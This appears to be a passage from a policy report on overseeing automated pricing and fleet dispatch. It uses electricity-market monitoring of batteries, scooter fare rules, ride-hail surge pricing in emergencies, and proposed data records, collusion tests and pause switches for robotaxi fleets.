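CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring is an independent monitor within the grid operator. It has each plant's bids, estimates of its costs, and a version of the market software that it can rerun with different bids. It can also ask a company to explain its conduct and hand over documents, as it did with JPMorgan. The public sees much less. California's published market data don't identify individual plants and batteries, though Texas's do, according to ESS News' *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California* (2026).

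The monitor can change little by itself, but it recommends new rules and refers suspected manipulation to FERC. PJM (2025), a grid operator in the eastern United States, suggests detecting withholding in its auctions for future capacity by asking whether keeping an asset out of the market would make sense if the owner had nothing else to sell, and whether keeping it out benefited the owner's other assets.

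To apply these questions to the battery in the earlier example, suppose its owner keeps it idle at 7 p.m. and can't use the charge later, giving up $7,650. If the missing power raises the price by $10 per MWh and the owner sells 1,000 MWh from other plants, those plants earn an extra $10,000. Keeping the battery idle loses money on its own but earns the company $2,350 overall, which is good evidence of withholding. This situation is realistic because established power companies own or control many of Australia's new large batteries, according to RenewEconomy. A city could ask the same two questions about parked robotaxis, treating the rest of the fleet as the other assets.

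A pivotal-supplier test looks for the opportunity to do this. If demand is 100 MW and all sellers together can supply 125 MW, a seller with 30 MW is pivotal because the others can supply only 95. It can ask a very high price for at least the last 5 MW. CAISO's monitor applies the test to the three largest suppliers together:

index = (supply available from everyone else + the three suppliers' minimum output) / demand

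An index below 1 means the market can't meet demand unless the three supply more than their minimum. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) gives an example from shortly before 7 p.m. on 21 August 2025, covering most of the western market that CAISO runs. The index was 118,903 / 125,165 = 0.95, so the market needed another 6,262 MW from the three. The index fell below 1 in 1.5% of the year's 15-minute periods, mostly between 6 and 9 p.m.

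Sellers who could raise the price may still choose not to. To check whether they did, the monitor reruns the day-ahead market with bids capped at its estimates of cost. In 2025, actual prices averaged $4.66 per MWh, or 12%, above the simulated competitive prices. The monitor judged the market competitive and attributed much of the gap's increase from 9.6% in 2024 to the way the simulation adjusts plants' start-up and minimum-output costs.

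### Replacing a bid before it sets the price

CAISO doesn't wait for an investigation when a few suppliers control the power that can relieve a congested line. Its software compares their bids with a default bid, an estimate of what the power costs them. If a bid is too high, the software replaces it with

the higher of the default bid and the market-wide price

For example, a gas plant near the congested line might bid $200. If its default bid is $40 and the market-wide price is $60, the software lowers the bid to $60. Nobody has to prove that the owner meant to do anything wrong. The plant still receives the local price, which may be higher than $60 if another plant sets it.

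According to CAISO's monitor, an average of 3,855 MW of day-ahead bids came under this procedure each hour in 2025, and the software lowered about 28% of them. The changes increased the plants' scheduled output by only about 27 MW. The effect could be small because most sellers would bid competitively anyway, or because they know the software would lower a high bid. The procedure lowers high bids for energy, so it would not have changed the −$30 bids that JPMorgan used to get its plants selected.

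### What monitors have found about batteries

CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) records that battery capacity on its grid grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW in December 2024. The total passed 17,000 MW a year later. The monitor estimates that batteries, including those combined with other plants, set the 15-minute price 37% of the time in 2025, while gas plants set it 31% of the time. It credits new batteries with helping to make the day-ahead market more competitive. It also found that batteries and hydroelectric plants submitted most of the high-priced bids that were above estimated cost.

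Some battery owners have exploited the same guarantee that JPMorgan did. Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* quotes an executive at a bidding company who says the monitor found owners shaping their bids to trigger recovery payments. Batteries received about $18 million in these payments in 2024.

A battery may sell its evening output a day ahead but run down its charge in the afternoon. In the evening, the software makes it buy back the power it can't deliver, and CAISO may cover part of the cost. This gives the owner less reason to keep the battery charged for the hours when the grid needs it most. Because the payment depended partly on the battery's own bid, an extreme bid could make the payment far larger than the actual loss.

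In November 2024, CAISO asked FERC to let it limit the bids used in this calculation. The monitor says the limit largely stopped owners from inflating the payments, though batteries still received over $9 million in 2025. It wants CAISO to make batteries generally ineligible because they don't have the start-up costs the guarantee was meant to cover. Exceptions would include batteries whose bids the software had lowered and those that CAISO's staff had ordered to run.

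### Estimating what a battery or a car gives up

Automatic replacement requires a reasonable estimate of cost, which is fairly easy to make for a gas plant. If the plant spends $28 per MWh on gas and $4 per MWh on other running costs, its cost is $32. CAISO adds 10%, for a default bid of about $35. The monitor can check the price of gas and the plant's efficiency without knowing what the owner expects to happen that evening.

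A battery's cost of selling power now depends mainly on the prices expected later. For a battery that can discharge for four hours, CAISO bases the default bid on the fourth-highest hourly price in the day-ahead market. If the four highest prices are $90, $80, $70 and $60, the default bid is $60 all day. A battery with that bid might sell for $62 at 3 p.m. and have nothing left at 7 p.m., when power is worth $90. The default bid, which is meant to control market power, would then make the evening shortage worse.

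The monitor recommends raising the default bid in the afternoon and lowering it in the evening, when owners have fewer later hours to save power for and are more likely to have market power. It found that changes of only 20% to 30% could help considerably. CAISO has no default bid for hybrids, which combine a battery with another source such as a solar farm, so its software can't replace their bids. In other western areas, battery owners negotiate default bids individually. In CAISO's *Supplemental Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Working Group Presentation* (2026), the monitor found these negotiated defaults reasonable, but they had hardly any effect on actual bids. A rough estimate of opportunity cost is therefore workable, but it has to be generous enough that it may rarely limit bids.

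A robotaxi's costs would be harder still to estimate. Driving a passenger to a distant suburb might cost the operator $4 in energy and wear, plus $15 in lost downtown fares. The lost fares depend on the time, the destination and the position of every other car, and the operator can probably forecast them best. A city that set the default fare too low could also lose the service, since a robotaxi, unlike a battery, can leave for another district.

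## Rules and switches that override automatic prices

California's grid operator can lower a power plant's bid automatically because it has an estimate of the plant's costs. Cities rarely have such estimates for scooters or taxis, so their overrides are cruder. Washington, D.C., requires electric scooter and bike rental companies to charge the same rate wherever a trip starts or ends. Uber and Lyft set fares with software, but turned off surge pricing in part of Brooklyn after a shooting in 2022.

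### The same rate everywhere

Riders find a dockless scooter on an app, pay by the minute, and leave it on the pavement when they finish. *Scooter Rides Aren't So Cheap Anymore* (Brasuell, 2019) reported that companies around Washington charged 24 to 39 cents a minute, and some added $1 to unlock the scooter.

The companies need permits from the District Department of Transportation (DDOT). DDOT's *Terms and Conditions for the Public Right-of-Way Occupancy Permit* forbid them to charge more because of where a trip starts or ends, but allow incentives for rebalancing. A company could use those incentives to charge by route in effect, by setting a high fare everywhere and taking $2 off rides that bring scooters back downtown.

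*Squeezing more Juice out of Lime* (Faltings, 2024) estimated what the rule costs and whom it helps. DDOT makes companies publish the location of every available vehicle, and Faltings recorded these locations once a minute from late November 2019 to early March 2020. Some companies' data identified each vehicle, so if a scooter disappeared from one place and reappeared in another, someone had probably ridden it there. For the other companies, Faltings inferred trips from the number of scooters in each area. If one area tends to lose a scooter when another gains one, people are probably riding between them.

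A regional travel survey gave the number of people making each journey by any mode of transport. Faltings then estimated how riders choose among eight fleets, given the fare and the walk to the nearest vehicle.

### A price list with 1,936 entries

To work out what companies would charge without the rule, Faltings divided the city into 22 areas and the day into four periods, so each fleet needed 22 × 22 × 4 = 1,936 fares. The Q-learning sellers in the collusion studies picked from a short list of prices, but that method is impractical here because even two possible values for each fare would make 2<sup>1,936</sup> different price lists.

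Faltings adapted another kind of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, which adjusts the fares directly. The software simulates days with randomly arriving riders, estimates how a small change in each fare would affect profit, and moves the fare a little in the profitable direction:

new fare = old fare + step size × estimated change in profit per $1 rise

Suppose a route sells 10 rides a day at $4, each ride costs $1 to provide, and every extra $1 on the fare loses three rides. At the current fare, each $1 increase would bring in $10 more from existing riders but lose three rides that each earned $3. The net change is 10 − 9 = +1, so with a step size of 0.02 the software raises the fare by 2 cents. It keeps raising the fare until about $4.17, where the two effects cancel out. The full calculation also counts what the scooter earns later in the day, so a ride that ends near the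 next customer can be worth a discount.

In a simple two-company market with equilibrium prices of 4.86 and 3.94, the software's average prices were within 0.01 of equilibrium. Faltings takes this as further evidence that reinforcement learning needn't lead to collusion. In this test, the software had a model of demand but no memory of past rounds, so it couldn't have learned to punish a rival.

### Who gains and who loses

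The table compares the most profitable single tariff with two kinds of flexible fare.

| Simulated weekday | Same tariff everywhere | Fares vary by route and time of day | Fares also vary with available vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 9,714 | 13,676 | 13,496 |
| Companies' profit | $18,344 | $24,544 | $24,257 |
| Benefit to riders | Baseline | $14,712 more | $14,034 more |

Flexible fares raise profit by 34% and rides by 41%, and riders gain more than twice as much as the companies. Faltings suggests that competition among the eight fleets explains why riders get the larger share. DDOT's *Shared Fleet Devices in the District* lists only four companies, so riders might now get a smaller share.

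In Faltings's scooter model, letting fares respond to the number of available vehicles doesn't improve results. It makes them slightly worse, which Faltings attributes to errors in the software's approximation. Scooters are plentiful and run out slowly, and unlike drivers, they can't move toward higher fares. A published timetable of fares would therefore work as well as live pricing, and an overseer could read it. But the model leaves out storms and concerts, when live pricing should help most.

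The gains are mostly downtown. Flexible fares increase the average number of available vehicles by 66% in one central area but reduce it in 14 of the 22 areas, by as much as 30%. Average fares for rides between areas rise for trips starting in 15 areas, by as much as $4.31, and fall for trips starting in the other seven. Riders starting in eight areas lose a combined $640 or so a day, while the two areas that benefit most each gain nearly $5,000. These figures are rough, because the gains for all the areas add up to about $18,700, well above the total in the table.

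The rule therefore helps people in outlying areas, especially those riding away from the centre, but it is a poor way to help people on low incomes. Faltings found that it does most for the middle of the income range, but by the study's equation that middle is a household income of about $160,000. Dropping the rule would on average benefit trips made by people on $50,000, although the benefit disappears if the trip ends three miles farther from the White House than it began. The income figures cover everyone who makes the same journey, not just scooter riders.

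The comparison probably makes the rule look more expensive than it is, for two reasons. DDOT's wording doesn't forbid fares that vary by time of day, but in the simulation only the flexible fares vary that way. The results also depend on an estimate that riders would pay $4.17 to avoid a one-minute walk, which is more than the $3.18 average price of a ride on one company's scooters. If riders would pay less than that to avoid the walk, having more scooters nearby is worth less to them.

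### Where the vehicles end up

Each simulated day starts with the vehicles in their actual average morning positions. Faltings calls the results a cautious estimate of the total gain, since companies that could also choose new positions would do better. But the simulation may understate the losses in outlying areas, because companies might put more scooters downtown overnight if rides there became more profitable.

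Faltings answers that DDOT separately requires vehicles in every ward (one of the city's eight districts) each morning. The 2020 terms required at least 20 per ward and 400 in areas with many poor or minority residents. But whole fleets had only 230 to 624 vehicles, and Faltings thinks DDOT probably didn't enforce those terms. DDOT's later scooter terms kept the uniform rate and set more realistic limits. They require at least 3% of a fleet's permitted number in each ward and never allow more than 35% in one ward. The minimum applies only between 5 and 7 a.m., so riders could still empty a ward by nine.

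A uniform fare would affect robotaxis differently from scooters. Scooters move mostly when customers ride them, so fares largely determine where they end up. A robotaxi operator could charge the uniform fare and still drive its cars back downtown empty.

### Turning off the surge in Brooklyn

A gunman opened fire on a subway train in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, at around 8:30 a.m. on 12 April 2022, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. Emergency alerts told people to avoid the area, and fares on Uber and Lyft jumped. FOX Business' *Uber and Lyft suspend surge pricing in area of Brooklyn subway shooting* (2022) reports a quote of $68.49 for a ride to Queens, and Gizmodo Australia (2022) reports one of nearly $100 for an 11-minute trip.

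After the Brooklyn subway shooting, riders were the first to complain publicly, posting screenshots on Twitter. Uber and Lyft then suspended surge pricing in the area, according to CBS News' *Lyft and Uber criticized for surge pricing after Brooklyn subway shooting*. Uber also capped fares across the city. The complaints may not have caused the change, because Uber has a round-the-clock security centre and a policy of capping fares immediately in a major emergency, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022). Uber also had a system that was supposed to recognise emergencies and limit fares, but Gizmodo Australia says Uber staff had to turn the surge off manually and the company didn't explain why the system had failed to prevent it.

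Uber said it acted soon after fares rose, but the news reports don't give a time. Davalos' article is timestamped 4:08 p.m., so the public record shows only that the delay was less than eight hours.

Lyft said it would adjust fares for "certain riders" without requiring them to apply or taking the money from drivers. Uber promised to work on refunds for unintended charges. Refunds help only people who paid, so someone who saw a $100 quote and walked home got nothing. In the company's data, that person would look like anyone else who checked a price and didn't book.

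International Business Times' *Brooklyn Subway Attack Causes Uber, Lyft Price Hike* lists similar earlier complaints after a hostage crisis in Sydney in 2014, attacks in London and New York in 2017, and a shooting in Seattle in 2020. After the London Bridge attack, Uber said it had suspended surge pricing around the area as soon as it heard, but riders in ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* said the surge lasted past midnight, about two hours after the attack. Both accounts could be true if fares stayed high outside the area Uber had chosen.

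Even the response that looks fastest may have been slower than reported. Digital Trends' *Uber rescinded automated surge pricing* puts a 2016 bombing in Manhattan at around 9:30 p.m. and Uber's announcement that it had turned off surge pricing at 9:46, about 16 minutes later. Most accounts put the explosion an hour earlier, which would make the delay about 75 minutes.

Public transport failures cause the same problem without an attack. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* reports that one Uber fare reached A$500 when a technical fault stopped trains across Sydney, and that the company later issued refunds. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes an agreement under which Uber takes part in the state's official response to transport disruptions and limits surge pricing until other transport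 is in place. This should speed up detection, because transport controllers usually know that trains have stopped before riders post screenshots of their fares.

### Limits that start with a declaration

Some laws limit fares once an official declares an emergency. The D.C. Code's *§ 50–301.31. Dispatch services* caps surge multipliers for ride-hailing companies in Washington during an emergency declared by the mayor. A company must set aside its three highest multipliers from different days in the previous 60 days and go no higher than the next one down. If its highest multipliers on separate days were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, the limit is 2.5.

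New York's attorney general agreed on a similar formula with Uber in 2014, according to City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. In a snowstorm in January 2016, the formula limited Uber's cheaper service to 3.5 times the normal rate, as Digital Trends reported, so a ride that normally cost $20 could still cost $70. The formula also sets a higher limit for a company that has had bigger surges in the past two months. Washington's law limits a multiplier, so an operator whose software quotes a complete fare without using one might argue that the law doesn't apply.

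Lawmakers are still changing these rules. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 771* (2026) revised the state's rules on ride-hailing prices in emergencies declared by the governor. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), a bill, would ban surge pricing in declared emergencies. BillTrack50 summarises a bill with the same aim and a penalty of $250 per occurrence. The penalty would be a strong deterrent if each ride counted as an occurrence, but trivial if a whole evening counted as one.

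A declaration is more useful for a snowstorm, which forecasters can predict, than after a shooting, when fares may peak before an official signs one. The reports from Brooklyn mention emergency alerts but no declaration, so a law like Washington's might not have applied.

Washington's uniform scooter rate avoids this problem because nobody has to notice an emergency, but according to Faltings' figures, it leaves riders worse off every weekday. An emergency switch doesn't affect ordinary fares, but somebody has to tell an attack from the end of a concert. Both produce a sudden burst of requests from one place, so the software probably needs outside information, such as a police alert. Leaving the surge on after an attack overcharges frightened people, while turning it off after a concert can leave thousands of people competing for a few cars.

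### What a freeze does to supply

Freezing fares makes rides cheaper without providing any more of them, and the extra requests can send drivers to distant pickups, which leaves them less time to carry passengers. A company that freezes fares in an emergency therefore needs another way to limit requests, such as refusing those from passengers far from an available driver.

Human drivers may also stay at home if their pay doesn't rise. Washington seems to accept this argument for taxis. In a snow emergency, the city adds a flat $15 to the metered fare, according to *snow emergency fare period declared*, a notice from its Department of For-Hire Vehicles. The city also limits surge fares on apps. The two policies are largely consistent, since a taxi meter can't raise fares in a storm by itself, while an app can raise them too much.

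A company can also raise drivers' pay without charging riders more. During the 2014 hostage crisis in Sydney, Uber offered free rides out of the city centre and promised to pay drivers at surge rates. Suppose a ride costs $20 and the driver normally gets $15. If the company doubles the driver's pay and keeps the fare at $20, it loses $10 a ride, or $20,000 over 2,000 rides. A large company could afford that for one evening, but might not want to do it through a week of snow.

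A price freeze wouldn't make robotaxis log off, but an operator can't attract more cars from people's driveways, and it can move its own cars elsewhere. If rides cost $20 in the frozen district and $36 across the boundary, software that maximises profit would send cars across the boundary, and the people the freeze was meant to protect would wait a long time for a low fare. A citywide cap like Uber's in Brooklyn weakens this incentive. An order to keep a certain number of cars nearby would address the problem directly, as long as the cars stayed out of the way of ambulances.

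Software that keeps learning could make the problem worse over time. If engineers left emergency periods in its training data, it would learn that districts with frozen prices are poor places for cars to wait. After enough emergencies, it might start moving cars away at the first sign of one, before anyone had turned off surge pricing.

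## What overseers would need to see and be able to do

A city that froze robotaxi fares in an emergency could check the price of a ride on any phone. The city would have much more trouble finding out whether the cars had left for areas where rides earn more, because the operator holds the records of where its idle cars are. Auditors and researchers have examined Citi Bike and Uber with partial data, and what they found and missed suggests what an overseer should ask for.

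### New York's audit of Citi Bike

Citi Bike publishes a live feed of the bikes, free docks and broken bikes at each station, in a standard format called the General Bikeshare Feed Specification. The feed keeps no history, so for a 2023 audit the New York City Comptroller saved it every 15 minutes through June and July, and counted a station as unusable whenever it had no bikes or no free docks.

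At peak times, the average station was unusable 9% of the time. In Manhattan below 59th Street the figure was 5%, and a typical outage lasted 22 minutes. In Sunset Park, Brooklyn, it was over 20%, and outages typically lasted more than three hours, as they did in Maspeth, Queens. Service was worst overall in the Bronx, where riders were 89% more likely to find a station unusable than riders in the other boroughs, and 52% of stations had at least one outage of more than eight hours. The areas with poor service had higher shares of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the system as a whole. Lyft's monthly reports average the whole system over 30 days, so they showed none of this.

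The city already had the power to act, and better data would not have helped much unless it was willing to use that power. Its contract allows a fine of $50 an hour when a station stays full or empty for more than an hour at peak times, or two hours off-peak, and the nearest station is also full or empty. The Comptroller counted 11,600 such cases in the two months, worth $812,000 in fines that the city never collected. In September 2018, only 57% of the bikes were available when the contract required 90%, and the city chose not to fine the operator then either.

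Readings 15 minutes apart can also miss a station being emptied. Suppose a crew like the one at Broadway moves all 35 bikes out of a station at a steady pace between 10:00 and 10:15, then returns them at the same pace by 10:30. An auditor who reads the feed at 10:07, 10:22 and 10:37 will record about 19, 16 and 35 bikes, and never see the station empty. Readings every minute would show it emptying and refilling.

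### Watching Uber from 43 accounts

Uber had no public feed of its cars, so for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote a script that imitated the Uber app on 43 accounts. They ran it for two weeks in midtown Manhattan and later for two weeks in downtown San Francisco, with each account reporting a fixed location. Every five seconds, each account received the surge multiplier, the expected wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars. The researchers counted a car as booked when it disappeared from the middle of the area.

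The method detected 97% of the taxis and 95% of the bookings in a test on a simulation built from records of New York taxi rides, for which the true numbers were known.

Researchers using 43 Uber accounts found that the company updated its prices every five minutes, separately for each of several areas with fixed boundaries. Surge pricing was in effect 14% of the time in midtown Manhattan and 57% of the time in downtown San Francisco. Around Times Square, a rider could have got a lower fare 10% to 20% of the time by walking into the next area. Some accounts also briefly received the previous period's price. About 90% of these errors reached only one of the 43 accounts at a time, so an auditor with a single phone could easily have missed them. Uber's engineers confirmed that a bug was sending out-of-date prices to random customers.

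The audit could not detect the scheme that drivers later used at Reagan airport. A car disappeared from the app whether its driver had accepted a ride or gone offline, and it came back with a new ID. Chen and colleagues knew that drivers were discussing such schemes online, but could not follow a driver from one session to the next. Uber's terms of service also stopped them from publishing their data, which makes their work harder to check.

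Drivers can get records that outsiders can't, because data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people request the data a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the replies that 258 British drivers received from Uber, covering 1.5 million trips. In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, passengers paid more, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and drivers spent more time waiting. Uber kept as much as half the fare on some trips. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not be typical, but a phone audit could not have measured Uber's share.

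A robotaxi fleet has no drivers who could request records. Its passengers could ask for records of their own trips, but those wouldn't show which cars were idle or why. An overseer therefore needs a legal right to the operator's records.

### What California collects

In California, robotaxi companies need one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to put their cars on the road and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. They report to the CPUC every quarter. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a table with one row for each trip and each unfulfilled request. Each row gives the time, the vehicle, the miles driven and the location by zip code and census tract.

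The decision added detailed reports on stopped cars. A "stoppage event" occurs when a robotaxi stops for a set time and can't proceed without outside help. If it lasts two minutes or more, the company must report where the car was, how long it stayed, whether it blocked a bus lane, crosswalk or fire station, and when staff arrived. Events of 30 seconds or more go into fleet totals. The definition is still in dispute. In a filing about an outage in San Francisco, Waymo argued that nobody can be certain a car needed remote help unless an expert reviews each case.

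The reports give the total miles that cars drove empty, and CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* also lists how long each car in the pilot programmes waits between trips. These figures don't show where the empty cars went or whether a waiting car was open to bookings. Neither document lists fares or time offline among the data it describes, although a third-party tally, Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, gives the share of trips that were paid.

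According to the same tally, Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025. A company can improve this rate by raising fares until fewer people request a car, so a high rate is not necessarily reassuring.

The reports are also slow and partly secret. A company has until 1 November to report what its cars did on 1 July. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every report on its commercial service since 2022, and in August 2026 the CPUC still listed all those claims as under review.

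Some cities get more data from scooter companies through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard that covers trips and whether a parked vehicle is available or out of service. Robotaxi companies could report the status of their parked vehicles in the same way.

### Five records to keep

The table below is a proposal. The last column compares it with the data that the CPUC's two documents describe.

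| Record | Failure it would reveal | In California's reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Every fare and incentive offered, including those that people declined | Fares that drive people away in an emergency; rewards for relieving a shortage that the same party created | Not listed |
| The start, destination and purpose of every empty drive | Dozens of cars on one dead-end street; cars that leave a district just before a check and return just after it | Miles only |
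| Each car's status: available, on a trip, charging, under repair or held back | Withholding | Waiting time, without the reason |
| The software's objective and version | A change of goal behind a change in service; a reward that invites gaming | Not listed |
| The data on rivals that the software received | Retaliation against price cuts; districts that rivals have quietly divided between them | Not listed |

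Overseers would need to see declined offers as well as completed trips, because the people a high fare harms most, such as anyone priced out after the Brooklyn shooting, may not take the trip.

Overseers would need to see the actual formula for the software's objective, including its weights. They could use a formula such as "fares minus running costs, minus $1 for each minute a rider waits" to work out how much extra profit would justify a longer wait, which they could not do with "we optimise for reliable service". Continuously learning software changes without a new release, so the operator would also need to save copies of it regularly.

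An operator could mislabel these records, for instance by listing a car as charging when it was holding the car back. An overseer could check the car's battery level before and after the reported charge, or request rides from phones around the city, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare the results with the operator's log. Such outside audits can help check the operator's data even when they miss many cars.

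### Tests on those records

The easiest test is to compare fares with a measure of demand that the operator doesn't control, as Schröder and colleagues did with the number of seats on arriving planes. Concert ticket sales and train failures would also work. If fares jump while these measures stay flat, the overseer should check the supply of cars next. A mismatch only justifies further investigation, because rain, for example, can raise demand for rides without raising ticket sales.

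Replaying a decision can help an overseer find its cause. The overseer loads the saved software and data from the time of the decision, changes one input, and runs the software again. Suppose the software quoted $30 at 7 p.m. while 20 working cars marked "held back" sat in a depot. If the replay quotes $24 with those cars available, holding them back raised the fare by $6. The operator may still have had a good reason, such as saving charge for the late evening. The replay is reliable only for the software's first response. After that, riders would have behaved differently, and the overseer would have to estimate how.

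Some failures appear only when two companies' software interacts. An independent laboratory could run the programs together before a major release, without showing either company the other's code. The test would have to cover many consecutive evenings and include riders who care about waiting times, neither of which Toft and colleagues' simulation of two fleets did. An operator might tune its software to behave well in the laboratory, so the overseer should change the simulated city from time to time and compare the results with records from real operations.

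Overseers need a live alarm for growing swings. They measure how far a price or a district's supply of cars moves from its normal level, then divide each swing by the one before. A ratio below 1 means the swings are dying out. In the electricity example where customers responded strongly, the price moved $10, $12 and then $14.40 from normal, a ratio of 1.2. At that rate, swings more than double in four steps, which is 20 minutes if each step takes five. A quarterly report would arrive months too late. A single large swing could just be caused by a concert, so the alarm should probably wait for two or three increases in a row.

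### A collusion test, step by step

Suppose two operators, A and B, both charge 1.90. Using the market from Wu and Zeevi, where running costs are zero, each company's sales are

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

An overseer would first have to estimate this formula from records of both companies' prices and bookings. It then gives the price that would earn a company most in the current round:

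best price = (2.5 + 0.4 × rival's price) / 2

If B charges 1.90, A's best price is 1.63. A earns 2.58 a round at 1.90 and would earn 2.66 at 1.63, so it gives up 0.08 a round by not undercutting B. On the collusion index used earlier, the two companies score 0.88, close to a perfect cartel.

The gap of 0.27 between the actual price and the best price could be due to chance. Suppose the overseer repeats the calculation for 49 evenings, and the gap averages 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the evenings are independent, the uncertainty is about 2 × 0.49/√49 = 0.14, so the true average probably lies between 0.13 and 0.41. That would be good evidence that prices are too high. But evenings in the same week share weather and events. If the seven weeks of data count as only seven independent observations, the uncertainty grows to 0.37, and the true average could be zero.

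Even a clear gap wouldn't show why prices are high. To find out, the overseer could run copies of both programs in the laboratory, cut A's price to 1.63 by hand, and watch how B responds.

| B's response to the cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.90 | B isn't retaliating, and may have misjudged demand |
| Falls to about 1.58 and stays near there | Ordinary competition, since 1.58 is now B's best price |
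| Falls to 1.20, then returns to 1.90 once A does | Punishment |

In the last row, B earns 2.34 at a price of 1.20, but it could have earned 2.48 at its best price. Software that gives up profit to hurt a rival, and stops when the rival's price goes back up, is behaving like a cartel member. The overseer should repeat the trial, because a program that is still experimenting might drop its price at random.

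The first step can fail in a way that hides collusion. If A's and B's prices have always moved together, the overseer will underestimate the effect of each company's own price, as the sellers did in the earlier example. The cartel price, 2.08, then appears to be the best price, and 1.90 looks modest. Small random price changes by each company would solve this but reduce the companies' revenue, a cost that Wu and Zeevi call an "exploration tax".

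This test covers only prices where both companies compete. If they have divided the city, the overseer would have to look for districts that one fleet avoids even though it could profitably serve them. A pivotal-supplier test, which electricity market monitors already use, would show where the remaining operator could raise its fares.

### Slowing a fleet down

An overseer who finds a problem needs a milder remedy than a ban. One option is a rate limit, which caps how fast a fare can change or how many empty cars can enter a street in an hour. A limit of ten empty cars an hour would have prevented most of the traffic that residents reported on Battleview Drive in Atlanta, whatever the cause.

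Rate limits contain swings but don't necessarily end them. In the earlier example of a district that suddenly lacked ten cars, a lag and a gain of 1.2 produced a shortage of 19 cars by the sixth step. If no more than five cars can enter or leave per step, the shortage goes 10, 10, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0, 5 and then keeps cycling between a surplus of five and a shortage of five. The limit prevents a collapse, but someone still has to lower the gain to stop the cycling.

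Smoothing has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues suggested that Uber average its new surge prices with recent ones, so that fares would change less abruptly. This would help riders and drivers plan, but it would also delay the response to a real shortage, and delay is one cause of swings.

### Pausing a fleet without blocking the street

A regulator's power to pause does not always let it stop a company's existing operations. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* explains that when staff suspend a company's request for new authority, the company keeps the authority it already has. The Department of Motor Vehicles can take driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023, but suspending a permit is a drastic response to a fault in pricing or parking.

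One intermediate proposal is to give overseers separate switches. The first would return fares to a published tariff, the second would stop empty vehicles from repositioning, and the third would stop new bookings while passengers finish their trips. A city could then correct a fault without stranding anyone. Each order should expire after a few hours unless the overseer renews it and gives reasons, since a forgotten pause could leave a district without service.

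Stopping every car where it stands would be dangerous because a citywide stop could block many streets at once, including to ambulances. California's Senate Bill 1246 lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) also reports the 30-minute threshold, which is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

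Cars under a pause order need somewhere to park. If San Francisco's 1,200 or so Waymo cars each took 20 feet, they would fill about four and a half miles of kerb. Depots could hold some of them. The city and the operator would need to agree in advance on places for the rest, away from fire stations and hospital entrances, and decide what a car should do if it loses its connection on the way.

### Who answers for the car

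In Atlanta, residents complained to Waymo about cars that Uber may have dispatched. Control could be divided further if people lend their own driverless cars to a platform. One company would have written the driving software, another would set the fare and decide where the car waits, and the owner would decide when it is available.

California is working on this. The CPUC (2025) opened a proceeding that covers partnerships between robotaxi operators and other passenger carriers, as well as personally owned driverless cars. In September 2026, a commissioner issued a proposed decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on part of the proceeding.

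One workable proposal is to make the platform that takes the booking or sends the empty car answer first to the public and the city when something goes wrong. The platform could then recover its costs from the maker if a wrong map caused the problem, or from the owner if a skipped repair did. Residents shouldn't need to know about a contract between two companies to get fifty cars off their street. The rule would also give platforms a reason to demand good records from makers. But a platform may pay for faults it couldn't have prevented, so the maker should still answer directly for crashes and traffic violations.

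Ride-hail workers and local officials have also asked the state to let local leaders regulate driverless cars, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Local officials are more likely to know which streets can't take twenty idle cars. But if every suburb set its own pricing and data rules, a single trip could fall under several sets of rules. It would make more sense for the state to decide which records and tests are required, and for cities to control kerbs, waiting places and short pauses.

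### What the pricing laws leave out

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It bars companies from using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the prices the software recommends. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enforced since November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law makes an exception for location data that ride-hailing companies use only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

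Neither law would cover most of the failures in robotaxi fleets. Two operators whose separate software learned to keep fares high would have no shared program and no agreement. Bichler and colleagues note that collusion without communication is legal in most jurisdictions. They contrast it with a British case in which poster sellers used simple software to run a cartel on Amazon. Ordinary competition law could handle that case because the sellers had agreed to the cartel. A single operator that parks cars to raise fares has nobody to collude with. New York's disclosure rule may not apply to a fare that rises for everyone at 6 p.m., because setting that fare needn't involve personal data.

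According to Chica and colleagues, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a 2024 federal bill, was aimed at pricing software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. The bill would miss robotaxi companies that watch each other's public fares. Chica and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for collusion to the software's learning rule. A regulator would need to see the software's objective to check that the penalty was there.

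Pricing laws also do little to govern where cars go. Rules on withholding and relocation probably fit better in permits, because a city or state can set permit conditions and change them as fleets grow. A general law against leaving cars idle would be a mistake, since a fleet needs some idle cars to keep pickup times short.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

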